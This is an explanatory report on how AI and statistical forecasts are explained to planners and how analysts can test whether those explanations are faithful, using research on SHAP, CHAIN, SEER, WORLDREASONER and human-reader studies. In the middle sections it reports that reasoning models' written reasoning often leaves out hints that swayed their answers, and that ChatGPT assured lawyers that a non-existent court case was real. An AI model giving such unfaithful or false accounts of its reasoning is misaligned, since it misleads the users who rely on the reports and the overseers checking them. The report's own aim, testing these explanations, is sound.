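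> Selling the maize through traders ranks above giving it away, mainly because it does less damage to farmers' income in April. Giving it away scores higher on reaching the poorest households.

The official can see which criteria decided the ranking and argue about their weights. But the report mentions farmers' income only because someone made it a criterion, and a harm nobody thought of would affect neither the ranking nor the text.

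### Putting a statistical forecast into words

Many forecasts come from statistical models that contain no causal graph. To explain these forecasts, developers often calculate feature attributions, scores for how much each input moved the prediction. SHAP, one of the two most common methods, starts from a baseline prediction, adds the inputs in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes.

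Suppose a model predicts 40,000 people in crisis when it has neither of its two inputs. It predicts 80,000 with rainfall alone, 100,000 with last month's maize price alone, and 120,000 with both. Rainfall adds 40,000 if it comes first and 20,000 if it comes second, so its score is 30,000. The price adds 60,000 or 40,000, so its score is 50,000. The scores and the baseline always sum to the prediction:

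120,000 = 40,000 (baseline) + 30,000 (rainfall) + 50,000 (price)

The other common method, LIME, fits a simple linear model that imitates the original one near the case in question, and takes its scores from that. A language model can turn either set of scores into prose:

> The forecast is 120,000 people, three times the baseline. High maize prices are the main driver, adding about 50,000. Low rainfall adds another 30,000, because families have harvested less food of their own.

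The language model writes this explanation after the forecasting model has produced its forecast. The figures come from the forecasting model, but the clause about families' own harvests comes from the language model's general knowledge, and the text doesn't show which parts came from which model.

Even the SHAP scores are not evidence about causes. They are calculated from the model and its inputs, without the true number of hungry people in January, so they would be the same if the forecast turned out to be double that number. An input can also get a high score because it predicts crises without causing them, as the level of food prices seemed to do in Machefer and colleagues' study.

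An official can still use the scores to look for false facts. For example, if the rain gauge was broken, about 30,000 of the forecast is in doubt. But the scores don't help the official decide whether lowering the price of maize would prevent the crisis.

In *From XAI to Stories* (XAI means explainable AI), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested what makes written explanations of forecasts better or worse. They forecast a French household's weekly electricity use with four models, then had three language models explain the forecasts for three different weeks. They gave the language models SHAP scores, LIME scores or no attributions, and tried eight styles of prompt. After excluding combinations that made no sense, they had 660 explanations. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

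Adding SHAP or LIME attributions made almost no difference to the explanations' average score, which was 4.28 with them and 4.24 without. Only relevance to experts clearly improved, from 3.78 to about 3.95. The choice of language model mattered far more, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and averaging their scores reduces any bias towards its own text but doesn't remove it. A plain prompt scored 4.35, nearly as high as the 4.44 for a method that merged seven drafts and used about seven times as much text.

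The language models' explanations of SARIMAX scored lowest, averaging only 4.10, even though SARIMAX accounted for more of the variation in electricity use than two of the other three models. SARIMAX is a classical statistical method whose coefficients a specialist can read directly. Lukassen and colleagues can only guess why the scores were low, but language models may have seen less text that explains such coefficients in plain words.

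The most important result for someone buying a system is that a language model given only the forecast, the recent figures and some error statistics can write an explanation that scores about as well as one based on the forecasting model's own attributions. A buyer couldn't tell the two apart from the accuracy score, because the judges were told to check only how well the text represented the information provided. Good prose is therefore not evidence that an explanation reports how the forecast was made.

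In a sample explanation from the study, the language model adds two reasons that aren't in the attributions: autumn weather may reduce the need for heating and cooling, and people spend more time at home on holidays. The explanation also lists last week's consumption as the main driver, adding about 12 kWh. But the five scores in the sample raise the baseline of 152 kWh only to 157, and the forecast is 175. If the scores are right, the other 18 kWh must come from inputs that the sample doesn't list and the explanation doesn't mention.

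The experiment included no human readers. Lukassen and colleagues point out that readers may rely too heavily on confident-sounding text, and that nobody has tested whether the best-scoring explanations lead to better decisions. They cite user studies of an earlier tool, where participants found SHAP-based stories convincing.

### Language models that search, reason and forecast

A language model can also do the whole job. The system takes a question and a cut-off date, searches for news, and discards reports that are irrelevant or too recent. The language model then reasons in writing and gives a probability. For the maize district, the result might be:

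> A June survey put the harvest a quarter below normal, and traders report few deliveries from other districts. After two earlier harvests of this size, maize prices rose by more than a third. The government could still release grain from its reserve, but it has not announced a sale. The probability that more than 100,000 people will be in crisis in January is 80%.

Here the text comes before the number, so the reasoning can influence the forecast. The official can look up the survey and ask about the grain reserve. But there is no rule for deriving 80% rather than 65% from these sentences, so the official can't recalculate the probability after finding a mistake.

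Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, replace part of that judgement with a calculation. Their system stores evidence in a causal-temporal hypergraph. "Causal-temporal" means that it records causal links and dates, and a hypergraph is a graph in which one connection can join several things at once, so that a single dated fact can involve a company, a product and a country. The system works as follows:

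1. A language model extracts dated facts from documents, along with links labelled "causes", "enables" or "prevents". Each link gets a strength between 0 and 1 for how directly the text supports it.
2. The system finds causal chains that end at the outcome in question. It multiplies the strengths along each chain and discounts old evidence, especially evidence many links away from the outcome.
3. If two chains on the same side share too many links, it keeps only the higher-scoring one.
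4. It combines the chains that favour the outcome, and separately those against it, and converts the balance into a probability.
5. It averages this with a probability that the language model gives after reading a summary of the evidence. The calculated figure gets more weight when the chains are numerous, strong and not all on one side.

The formula for combining chains in step 4 is:

combined score = 1 − (1 − score of chain 1) × (1 − score of chain 2) × …

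CHAIN improved accuracy with all three of the older language models that Liu and colleagues tested. With DeepSeek-V3, it answered 75.6% of questions correctly on the four main datasets, up from 63.1% when the model answered directly, and its Brier score fell from 24.4% to 17.9%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 25%. The gains were smaller on four datasets chosen to be less like the main ones, where GPT-4o-mini went from 59.0% to 64.6% correct. When the researchers gave CHAIN and three other search-based methods the same small document collections for each subject, CHAIN beat the next best method by only 0.4 percentage points.

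In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question was whether IBM would launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. The language model put the probability at 60%. CHAIN found 34 chains in favour and 5 against, which gave a calculated probability of 99.999%. The weighted average of the two probabilities was 84%. IBM did launch the product. The explanation was one sentence saying that the evidence "consistently supports" IBM's expansion into this area and makes a launch likely.

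A planner reading that sentence would not learn about the five opposing chains or the 60%, or why the calculation came so close to certainty. The formula treats chains as independent, so ten chains that each score only 0.5 combine to 0.999. Removing chains that share links doesn't fully solve this, because two chains with different links can still come from the same press release.

The order of writing is a problem here too, because CHAIN's prompt has the language model list its probabilities first and put a "concise causal explanation" at the end of the same reply. The system then averages the model's probability with the calculated one, so the final forecast can differ from the one the model explained. The planner can treat the sentence as a summary of some of the evidence, but not as an account of how the system reached 84%. Liu and colleagues recruited no human readers.

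*SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts series of numbers, such as the price of computer memory, and learns causal rules from its mistakes. During training, a language model searches for news, writes its reasoning and forecast together, then compares them with what happened. It records which searches would have helped, which kinds of news to ignore, and general rules about causes and effects. The researchers freeze these notes before testing.

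In one example, the system forecasts the price of a 64 GB memory module from May 2025, when it cost about $230. The news reports say that manufacturers are moving production to a more profitable kind of memory. One of the learned rules treats this as a supply squeeze, so the system multiplies the price by 1.78 at the start of the next quarter and by 1.43 at the start of the following quarter, giving about $409 and then $585. A stock manager can dispute the news, the rule or either multiplier and work out how the forecast would change.

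Tan and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.8. Errors are average absolute errors, so lower is better. The stock task was to predict whether a share would rise, fall or stay about the same the next day.

| What the language model used | Memory price, 6 months ahead | Electricity demand | Temperature | Stock direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
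| Past figures only | $376.5 | 1,642 | 2.88 | 36.6% |
| Past figures and news | $287.9 | 1,620 | 2.59 | 36.9% |
| With learned searching and filtering | $303.7 | 1,660 | 2.59 | 37.0% |
| With learned causal rules as well (full SEER) | $240.3 | 1,473 | 2.55 | 38.3% |

Full SEER also had lower errors on these tasks than all 15 other forecasting methods tested. Across seven tasks, it improved on forecasts made from past figures and news by an average of 10.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, and by 5% to 11% with three other language models. Without the causal rules, the improvement with Claude Opus 4.8 was only 0.9%.

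The forecasts got worse without the rules, so they must have depended on them, which is some evidence that the explanations are faithful. But this evidence applies to the system as a whole and doesn't prove that the rule named in a particular explanation determined that forecast. It also doesn't show that the rules are true. The memory-price rules came from 15 months of prices, and prices in the same market tend to rise and fall together, so a rule could fit that period well and fail in the next one.

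Tan and colleagues used another language model, Grok, to compare the quality of the written reasoning from full SEER and from a version with only past figures and news. Grok rated full SEER's reasoning better in 56% of cases and the simpler version's better in 17%. Human experts had checked the filter that keeps out news from after the cut-off date, but the researchers did not give the explanations to human readers.

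### Logged changes to a baseline

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, leave the original forecast in place and have a language model edit a copy. The system, from the travel company Trip.com, can multiply, add to or limit the values over a range of dates, or replace individual values. It cannot alter past data or the baseline. Each change needs a reason, evidence and a level of confidence, and goes into a log. An entry for the maize district could look like this:

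> **Baseline:** 100,000 people in January
>
> **Change:** multiply by 1.2, giving 120,000
>
> **Reason:** The baseline extends the trend of the last three years and does not reflect this year's small harvest. After the last harvest of this size, the number in crisis was 20% above the trend.
>
> **Evidence:** June harvest survey; past caseload records
>
> **Confidence:** 0.7

The reason accompanies the change to the baseline of 100,000. An official who rejects the reason knows that the forecast goes back to that baseline. The log contains very little about where the 100,000 came from, so most of the forecast is still unexplained.

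Liao and colleagues tested the system on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. Over the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, its average error was 102 tickets a day on the dataset's rescaled figures, compared with 857 for the unedited forecast from TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, and 507 for Prophet, a forecasting tool that had information about holidays. Over a 126-day period with four holidays, the edited forecast had the lowest error during each holiday. Its average error for the whole period was 186, well below TimesFM's 260 but slightly above Prophet's 183.

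The log makes some mistakes visible. For Spring Festival, the system replaced the baseline with daily sales from the previous year's holiday. The entry covers nine days in 2026 but cites only eight from 2025. A planner could notice this mismatch, which an unexplained total would hide, and ask where the ninth figure came from.

The confidence levels are labels for types of evidence. In the instructions for planning individual holidays, 0.9 means that two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 means that there is only one strong piece, and 0.3 means that the change rests only on a user's instruction. Nobody has measured how often a change with a confidence of 0.7 turns out to be right, so the levels are less informative than they look.

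No planners took part in the tests, and Liao and colleagues leave user approval of important changes for future work. The system's instructions rank what a user says last, below lessons from earlier forecasts and figures from the same period in previous years. That would include a relief official's report that the main road into the district has just closed.

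## Checking the explanation before a planner reads it

A planner making a decision has little time to test an explanation, so an analyst should test it beforehand. The analyst should check whether the causal chain is valid, whether the forecast number follows from the links in that chain, and whether the text accurately describes how the system made the forecast. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail the other two.

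### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose the relief official in the invented maize district had received an earlier forecast, a year before the possible crisis, when the rainy season was only half over. The explanation gives a probability for each step:

- There is an 80% chance that rainfall stays well below average.
- If it does, there is a 70% chance that the harvest is at least a quarter smaller than usual.
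- If both happen, there is a 75% chance that the price of maize rises beyond what poor households can pay. More than 100,000 people would then be in crisis.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of these figures:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42

Readers tend to miss that the chain as a whole isn't more likely than not, even though each step is. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a price rise in an ordinary year would be the wrong figure for the third step.

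A crisis could also come about in another way. For example, a fuel shortage could make maize expensive after a normal harvest. The chain fails 58% of the time, and if a crisis happens in 20% of those cases, the total probability is:

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.20 = 0.536, or about 54%

Adding the probabilities of the two chains is a mistake because it double-counts any year in which both happen.

Explanations rarely give a figure like the 20%, but the analyst can work it out by subtracting 0.42 from the stated forecast and dividing the result by 0.58.

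| Stated forecast | Chance of a crisis when the chain fails |
|---|---|
| 35% | Impossible (less than zero) |
| 42% | 0% |
| 54% | About 20% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 95% | 91% |

A forecast of 35% contradicts its explanation, because the chain alone should cause a crisis 42% of the time. Either one step is less likely than stated or the forecast is too low. A forecast of 42% assumes nothing else could cause a crisis.

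A forecast of 75% implies a crisis in more than half of the cases in which the chain fails. The analyst can compare that with the district's history. If crises have been rare in years without a drought, the forecast is probably too high, and if they have been common, the explanation has left out a major cause. Here 75% is both the average of the three probabilities and the probability of the last step, so the forecaster may have averaged the steps or forgotten that the earlier ones were uncertain.

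This check can reveal that figures contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. Figures can also agree and still all be wrong, and a language model could generate link probabilities to fit a forecast it has already given.

The check also needs real probabilities. The link strengths in CHAIN measure how well a text supports each link, so multiplying them doesn't give the probability of an outcome. When an explanation gives amounts instead of probabilities, the analyst can recalculate the total. The sample explanation of electricity use in the previous section would fail this check.

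### Changing a stated cause

The analyst can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one of the causes it mentions and running the system again. For the forecast of 120,000 people in crisis, the explanation starts with rainfall 30% below average. If the system calculates its forecast through the links in the explanation, changing rainfall to normal should bring the forecast down to 40,000, the figure for a normal January. If the forecast stays at 120,000, rainfall did not determine it. A fall to 110,000 would suggest that rainfall matters much less than the explanation implies.

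This test can be misleading if the system has several related inputs. Suppose it also receives the harvest estimate. If an analyst changes only the rainfall, the inputs describe a strange season, with normal rain and a harvest that is still a quarter smaller than usual. A sound system might barely change its forecast, because the harvest estimate already reflects the drought. The analyst should also try changing the rainfall, harvest and price together.

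Language models can give different forecasts when asked the same question twice, so the analyst needs to run the original question several times to see how much the forecast varies.

Changing inputs that the explanation doesn't mention is just as important. If changing last year's caseload moves the forecast by 50,000 people, the explanation has left out an important input.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether the reasoning that models write before answering leaves out things that influenced the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they do write may leave out even more.

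A forecasting model might copy the figure 120,000 from a news article about another agency's estimate, then write an explanation about rain and maize prices. Removing that article and running the system again would reveal that the forecast came from the estimate.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such failures are to be expected. When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text the same way it generated the answer. It has no record of its internal calculations to consult. Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had given them was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and that they could find it in legal databases, but the case didn't exist.

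Sarkar's argument means that an analyst can't check a model's explanation by asking the model to confirm it, though the explanation may still be correct. The analyst needs evidence from outside the model's text, such as a source document or a second run with different inputs.

A forecast may not follow from its explanation, even when the explanation is correct and comes first. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Naïve Prompting* with 71 forecasting tasks, each pairing a series of past figures with a written note that should affect the forecast. In one task, the past figures include zeros from maintenance periods, which the model should ignore when it projects the trend.

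The models first explained how the note should affect the forecast, then gave their forecasts. The researchers had written down the correct effect for each task, and five people had checked each one. Three language models then judged whether the explanations matched the written effect. A forecast counted as improved if the note at least halved the error in the period the note affected.

The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and an improved forecast on 75% of the tasks. No incorrect explanation came with an improved forecast, but models of every size sometimes explained the effect correctly without improving the forecast, which Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap". A general weakness with numbers probably didn't cause this gap, because without the notes the leading models forecast about as well as Chronos, a model built for forecasting.

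The threshold is strict, so some of these failures may be forecasts that moved in the right direction but not far enough. However, the pattern was similar with thresholds from 30% to 80%.

For the maize district, a model might correctly explain that a government grain sale will lower prices and reduce the number of people in crisis, but still forecast 120,000. A planner who checked only the reasoning would miss this mismatch. The analyst can find it by running the system with and without the news of the sale and comparing the forecasts.

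### Predicting the system from its explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict the system's output, which researchers call simulatability. An official who understands why the system forecast 120,000 should be able to predict roughly what it would forecast after a good harvest.

Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *XForecast*, tested written explanations of forecasts on yearly series from three public datasets, one of them on tourism. They used five forecasting methods to extend each series, and a language model wrote an explanation after seeing the past figures and the forecast. GPT-4 then stood in for a human reader. It received the past figures and the explanation, but not the forecast, which it had to predict. The researchers measured the gap between GPT-4's prediction and the actual forecast on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.

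For the tourism data and a forecasting method called DeepAR, the average gap was 0.46 without an explanation and 0.29 with one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 an explanation of a random forecast instead, the gap still fell to 0.34, so about 70% of the improvement came without any information about the real forecast. The random forecast's explanation probably helped because it still summarised the past figures.

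The explanation of the real forecast did better than the random one in all 15 combinations of dataset and forecasting method, although the difference was sometimes tiny. Anyone repeating this test should also include a dummy explanation, because an explanation looks more informative than it is when the only comparison is with giving no text.

An explanation can also pass the test by revealing the forecast itself. One of the samples describes a forecast that rises slightly and then levels off. A reader can draw that line without learning why the system predicted it.

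The researchers tried to address this by testing each explanation on new data. GPT-4 wrote a program that generated a new series to fit the explanation, and the forecasting method produced a forecast for it. GPT-4 then predicted that forecast from the original explanation. Explanations helped here too, but because the new series was designed to match the explanation, a description of the old forecast might still give away much of the new one.

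In a smaller test with 20 series, people drew the forecast they expected before and after reading the explanation. Explanations that had helped GPT-4 improved people's drawings by 5%, while explanations that had not helped it made the drawings 11% worse. This suggests that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human readers on these examples. But the researchers had picked only examples on which their two automated tests agreed, so the test left out less clear cases.

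The choice of reader model also matters. Aksu and colleagues tried Llama-3 but decided against it because explanations hardly helped it and sometimes made its predictions worse. Without explanations, Llama-3 predicted the forecasts much better than GPT-4 did. Choosing a reader model that benefits from explanations biases the test toward finding that explanations help.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a larger test with human readers, using yes-or-no questions instead of forecasts. The 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

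The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Seeing the task a second time might explain some of the increase in both confidence and accuracy.

The explanations were most useful when they contained a rule that also applied to the new question. A participant read in one explanation that programmes offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. From this, a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

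After reading the explanations, participants in the study felt much more confident that they could predict what GPT-4 would do, but their predictions were only slightly better. This is a reason not to ask planners whether they understand the system, although confidence in predicting GPT-4 is different from a planner's confidence in a forecast.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, and explanations helped the models far more than they helped people. The weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions people had answered, a language model matched the human participant's prediction only about 60% of the time. A good result with an automated reader is therefore weak evidence that planners will benefit.

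This test also shows little about faithfulness. For the automated readers, explanations that GPT-4 and two other models wrote after answering helped about as much as reasoning they wrote beforehand. An explanation could accurately describe a model's habits but not how the model reached a particular answer.

### Comparing forecast chains with what happened

Once an event is over, researchers can identify which earlier events seem to have led to it. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) used this hindsight to check the reasoning behind forecasts as well as the answers. They collected 345 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, 248 from news stories and 97 from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. One question was whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users.

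For each question, the researchers chose a pretend forecast date, usually halfway between the question's start and the date its outcome became known. A filter hid every article from that date onwards. The model produced an answer, a probability and its sources, and in some settings also a causal graph of the events it predicted would matter.

To have something to compare these graphs with, the researchers had one language model read articles from the whole period, including those published after the forecast date, and write an account of how the outcome came about. Another model turned that account into a graph of dated events, with a score for how strongly each event had influenced the outcome. The five highest-scoring events became the "key events" for that question.

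The researchers compared three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that were right.
- **Key-event recall** is the share of the key events that appear in the forecast graph. The description has to be similar and the date has to be within seven days.
- **Source precision** is the share of the forecast's sources that also appear in the hindsight evidence.

The main comparison used 120 of the questions and six language models. For each model, it excluded any question that began before the model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends, because that data might have included the outcome. This left 525 pairs of a model and a question.

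| What the model could do | Accuracy | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – | – |
| Draw a causal graph from memory | 56.6% | 4.9% | – |
| Search for articles | 68.8% | – | 62.9% |
| Search and draw a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Forecast one day before the outcome was known | 74.7% | 14.4% | 68.4% |

Searching for articles raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Adding a causal graph then lowered it from 68.8% to 64.4%, and all six models did worse with the graph than with search alone. The average difference might be partly due to chance, since the models answered many of the same questions. But the results don't support the idea that drawing a causal graph makes a forecast more accurate.

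Chi and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble with the last step, weighing conflicting evidence and turning it into a probability. The multiplication check might help with that step, but only if the graphs included conditional probabilities. The hindsight graphs have strengths and confidence levels instead.

When models could search and draw a graph, the graphs behind correct forecasts contained 10.8% of the key events, and those behind wrong forecasts contained 8.0%. With five key events per question, that is an average of about half an event per graph for correct forecasts and slightly less for wrong ones. A planner would therefore learn very little about whether a forecast was right by counting the key events in its graph.

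Sources were more informative. When the model used a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for wrong ones. The difference was much smaller with search alone, at 63.7% and 61.5%. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong forecasts with a graph sometimes had more relevant sources than correct ones.

The low scores for key events don't necessarily mean that the forecast graphs were wrong, because the hindsight graphs also contain errors. Human reviewers checked 492 events from the hindsight graphs and accepted 336, or 68.3%. They rejected 113 for factual errors, most often because the source didn't support the event, and left 43 undecided. Some events had the wrong date, and reviewers could not confirm that 26 events had happened as described.

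The reviewers also didn't check every causal link or influence score, so they could approve an event that happened even if its claimed effect on the outcome was doubtful. A forecast graph can therefore lose points for leaving out an event that had no effect, or gain points for repeating a mistake that another language model made in hindsight.

The rules for building the graphs may have made this worse. Each graph needed more than ten events and a chain at least three links long, and the software added intermediate events if the graph was too small. This could lead to unnecessary events when an outcome has one simple cause. Key-event recall is best understood as a measure of agreement with a plausible account of what happened.

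A buyer should ask when the test questions were written, because a vendor who tests a new model on old crises may be measuring its recall. In the study, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly from memory, but its accuracy fell to 52.7% after the researchers removed those that began before its knowledge cut-off.

### Asking people and language models to judge the chain

An explanation of a forecast about next January can't yet be checked against what happened. Experts or another language model can judge whether each link in the causal chain is plausible, but this can miss problems with the chain as a whole. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cold weather narrowing blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, which causes a stroke, which causes death. Each link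 can be true, but cold weather usually doesn't raise blood pressure enough to cause a stroke.

The researchers had nine language models generate chains of events linking causes to effects that people had mentioned in arguments about climate change. The models then judged the chains one link at a time. A link counted as valid only if a model answered "yes" when asked whether the first event causes the second and "no" when asked the reverse.

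The models often answered "yes" both times. They accepted about half of the links even when the researchers had reversed them. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because effects can feed back into their causes. For example, melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more heat and cause more melting. The loop between maize prices and planting could fail the same test even though its links are real.

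Wording also affected the answers. Asking "Is B caused by A?" instead of "Does A cause B?" changed roughly a tenth to a quarter of them. For reversed links, the rewording changed a quarter to a half. An analyst who uses a language model as a judge should ask each question both ways and look more closely at any link where the answers differ.

The researchers then compared the models with ten master's and PhD students in communication. They chose 18 cause-effect pairs and took two chains for each pair, the one the models supported most and the one they rejected most. Four students judged each chain.

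Of the 36 chains, the students accepted 27 and disagreed with the models on half. The models had supported 18 chains and rejected 18, so students accepting 27 at random would also have disagreed with them about half the time. For example, nearly all the models rejected a chain from climate change to endangered species through acidic oceans, dying shellfish and collapsing fish populations, but all four students accepted it.

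The students barely agreed with one another, so the result is weak evidence that the models were wrong. Their agreement score was 0.084, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The students knew about argumentation but were not climate scientists, and they had different ideas about how detailed a chain should be.

So neither group provides a reliable standard. An analyst can still get more useful answers by asking specific questions. Two market traders may disagree about whether "the harvest raises the price" is a valid link, but both can say whether local maize became more expensive after the last three poor harvests.

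### Testing against known causes

Researchers could score causal chains properly if they knew the real causes in advance. That is almost never possible in a real society, so DARPA paid teams to build artificial societies. Its Ground Truth programme aimed to test whether social science methods could identify the causal rules that programmers had put into a simulation (DARPA, 2017).

*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes four simulated societies, which dealt with city life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. The simulated people made decisions and affected one another and their surroundings. Because the researchers had the code, they could draw the true causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B meant that the program used A to calculate B.

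Separate research teams had to investigate these societies without seeing the code. They could request surveys, interviews and experiments, and a third group passed messages between the teams so that nobody gave away the rules. The research teams then took three tests:

- In the "explain" test, they drew the causal graph.
- In the "predict" test, they answered questions about what would happen, such as how many people a disease would infect.
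- In the "prescribe" test, they recommended actions to achieve a goal. Naugle (2020) gives the example of directing government aid to different regions to minimise deaths from a hurricane.

*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of two teams that took the tests in three rounds. The teams were fairly good at avoiding factors that didn't exist, since 50% to 100% of the factors in their graphs were real, but they found only 6% to 62% of the factors in the simulations.

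The teams did much worse on links. In the most accurate graph, 43% of the links were real, but the team had found only 14% of the links that existed. No team found more than 27% of the links in any test, and in some tests a team found none. This was partly because a team couldn't find a link between two factors if it had missed one of them.

More data didn't reliably help. A third team tried its method on the data the other teams had collected, then on all the data the simulations had produced. With the full data, the share of its links that were real rose from about 13% to 28% for disaster response but fell from 6% to 3% for financial governance.

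These experts could experiment far more freely than a relief agency can. Judging by their scores, a causal graph of a real food crisis will probably contain false links and leave out many real ones, even when the people who drew it were careful.

The programme also tested whether better causal graphs went with better predictions. The graph scores alone explained about 1% of the variation in prediction results and 9% of the variation in how well the recommendations worked. Causal knowledge had a larger role, especially for recommendations, in an analysis that combined the scores with features of the simulations, but that analysis had only 18 results for each test.

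The graphs from the first test might not have mattered because the teams' prediction methods made little use of them, as the teams told Naugle and colleagues. A planner who received a team's causal explanation and its forecast for the same society would have been looking at an unfaithful explanation, because the forecast didn't come from it.

In the city-life simulation, both teams' recommendations all succeeded in the last two rounds, even though the teams had found only 11% to 17% of the links. A plan can work if it depends on the few links the team got right. Checking the links a plan relies on is therefore more useful to a planner than scoring the whole graph.

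A buyer could run a small version of this test. For example, a programmer could take the maize district's links from rainfall to harvest to price, add a few more, and generate 20 years of figures and market reports from them. The buyer would give these to the forecasting system and count how many of the links its explanations include and how many false ones they add. A good score wouldn't prove that the system works in a real district, where reports are incomplete and contradict each other. But a system that can't find the causes in tidy, invented data is unlikely to do better with real reports.

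## How planners respond to an explained forecast

In experiments on explained forecasts, participants usually see a graph of past figures, a forecast and an explanation. They can keep the forecast or replace it with their own, and researchers have often counted keeping it as a success.

People tend to adjust forecasts that are already good. *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes an earlier experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which students kept changing forecasts even though they could see on screen that the changes were costing them money. An explanation that prevents such changes improves accuracy, but only if the original forecast is good. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) cites a case study of a British pharmaceutical company. Managers there made forecasts worse on average when they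 raised them, especially by small amounts, but improved them when they lowered them by a large amount, so an explanation that discouraged every change would have prevented useful ones too.

### Explanations and acceptance

Gönül and colleagues tested whether the length and tone of an explanation affect how readily people accept a forecast. They gave each of 116 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey 30 graphs labelled as share prices. Every graph came with a point forecast for the next week, a 95% interval and an explanation. The explanations were either short (about a line) or long (four or five lines), and either confident, with words like "definitely", or tentative, with words like "probably". Each student saw only one of the four combinations.

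The researchers generated the share prices artificially from a trend and random noise, and used a standard statistical method to extend each series into a forecast. One explanation was that a new government subsidy had caused a recent rise, that the rise was excessive, and that the price would drop. There was no subsidy, so the explanation was not valid. It was also not faithful, because the statistical method had used only the past prices.

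Students still found the explanations somewhat helpful. One class of 47 gave them an average rating of 2.36 on a scale where 1 meant misleading, 2 meant no real value and 3 meant helpful.

| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Intervals changed | Average change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
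| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Neither length nor confidence had an overall effect on how often students changed a forecast. The combination of the two made a small difference, but only for intervals. In their abstract, Gönül and colleagues write that long, confident explanations were more effective at getting interval forecasts accepted. Students who read those explanations did make the smallest changes to the intervals, but students with short, tentative explanations left the most intervals alone. The results section is more cautious and reports no support for either of the two hypotheses, that long explanations persuade better than short ones and confident ones better than tentative ones. (For three of the four groups, the number of forecasts in the results also doesn't match the stated group size, which is another reason not to rely on such small differences.)

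The ratings were much more strongly related to whether students accepted a forecast. Students changed 26.9% of point forecasts when they rated the explanation helpful, 41.3% when they saw no real value in it and 54.8% when they found it misleading. Their final forecasts were more accurate after explanations they rated helpful, with an average error of 16.0%, compared with 26.6% after ones they rated misleading.

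The study does not establish that helpful explanations produce better forecasts. A student who already agreed with a forecast may have liked its explanation for that reason. The statistical method also suited these artificial series, so leaving the forecast alone was usually best, regardless of the explanation.

The experiment measured acceptance and accuracy but not error detection, because the researchers didn't plant any bad forecasts. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether having one made students more accepting.

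Önkal and colleagues included such a group two years later, in an experiment with 128 business students and 18 artificial series. An expert on share prices had adjusted the statistical forecasts and written a reason for each adjustment. All students received the adjusted forecasts, and some also saw the expert's reasons, the original forecasts or both.

| Shown with the adjusted forecast | Point forecasts changed | Average error of final point forecasts | Intervals changed | Final intervals containing the true value |
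|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 77.1% | 12.2% | 88.4% | 85.7% |
| Original forecast | 77.2% | 10.6% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Explanation | 52.3% | 11.1% | 69.1% | 89.6% |
| Explanation and original forecast | 57.1% | 10.7% | 64.6% | 94.8% |

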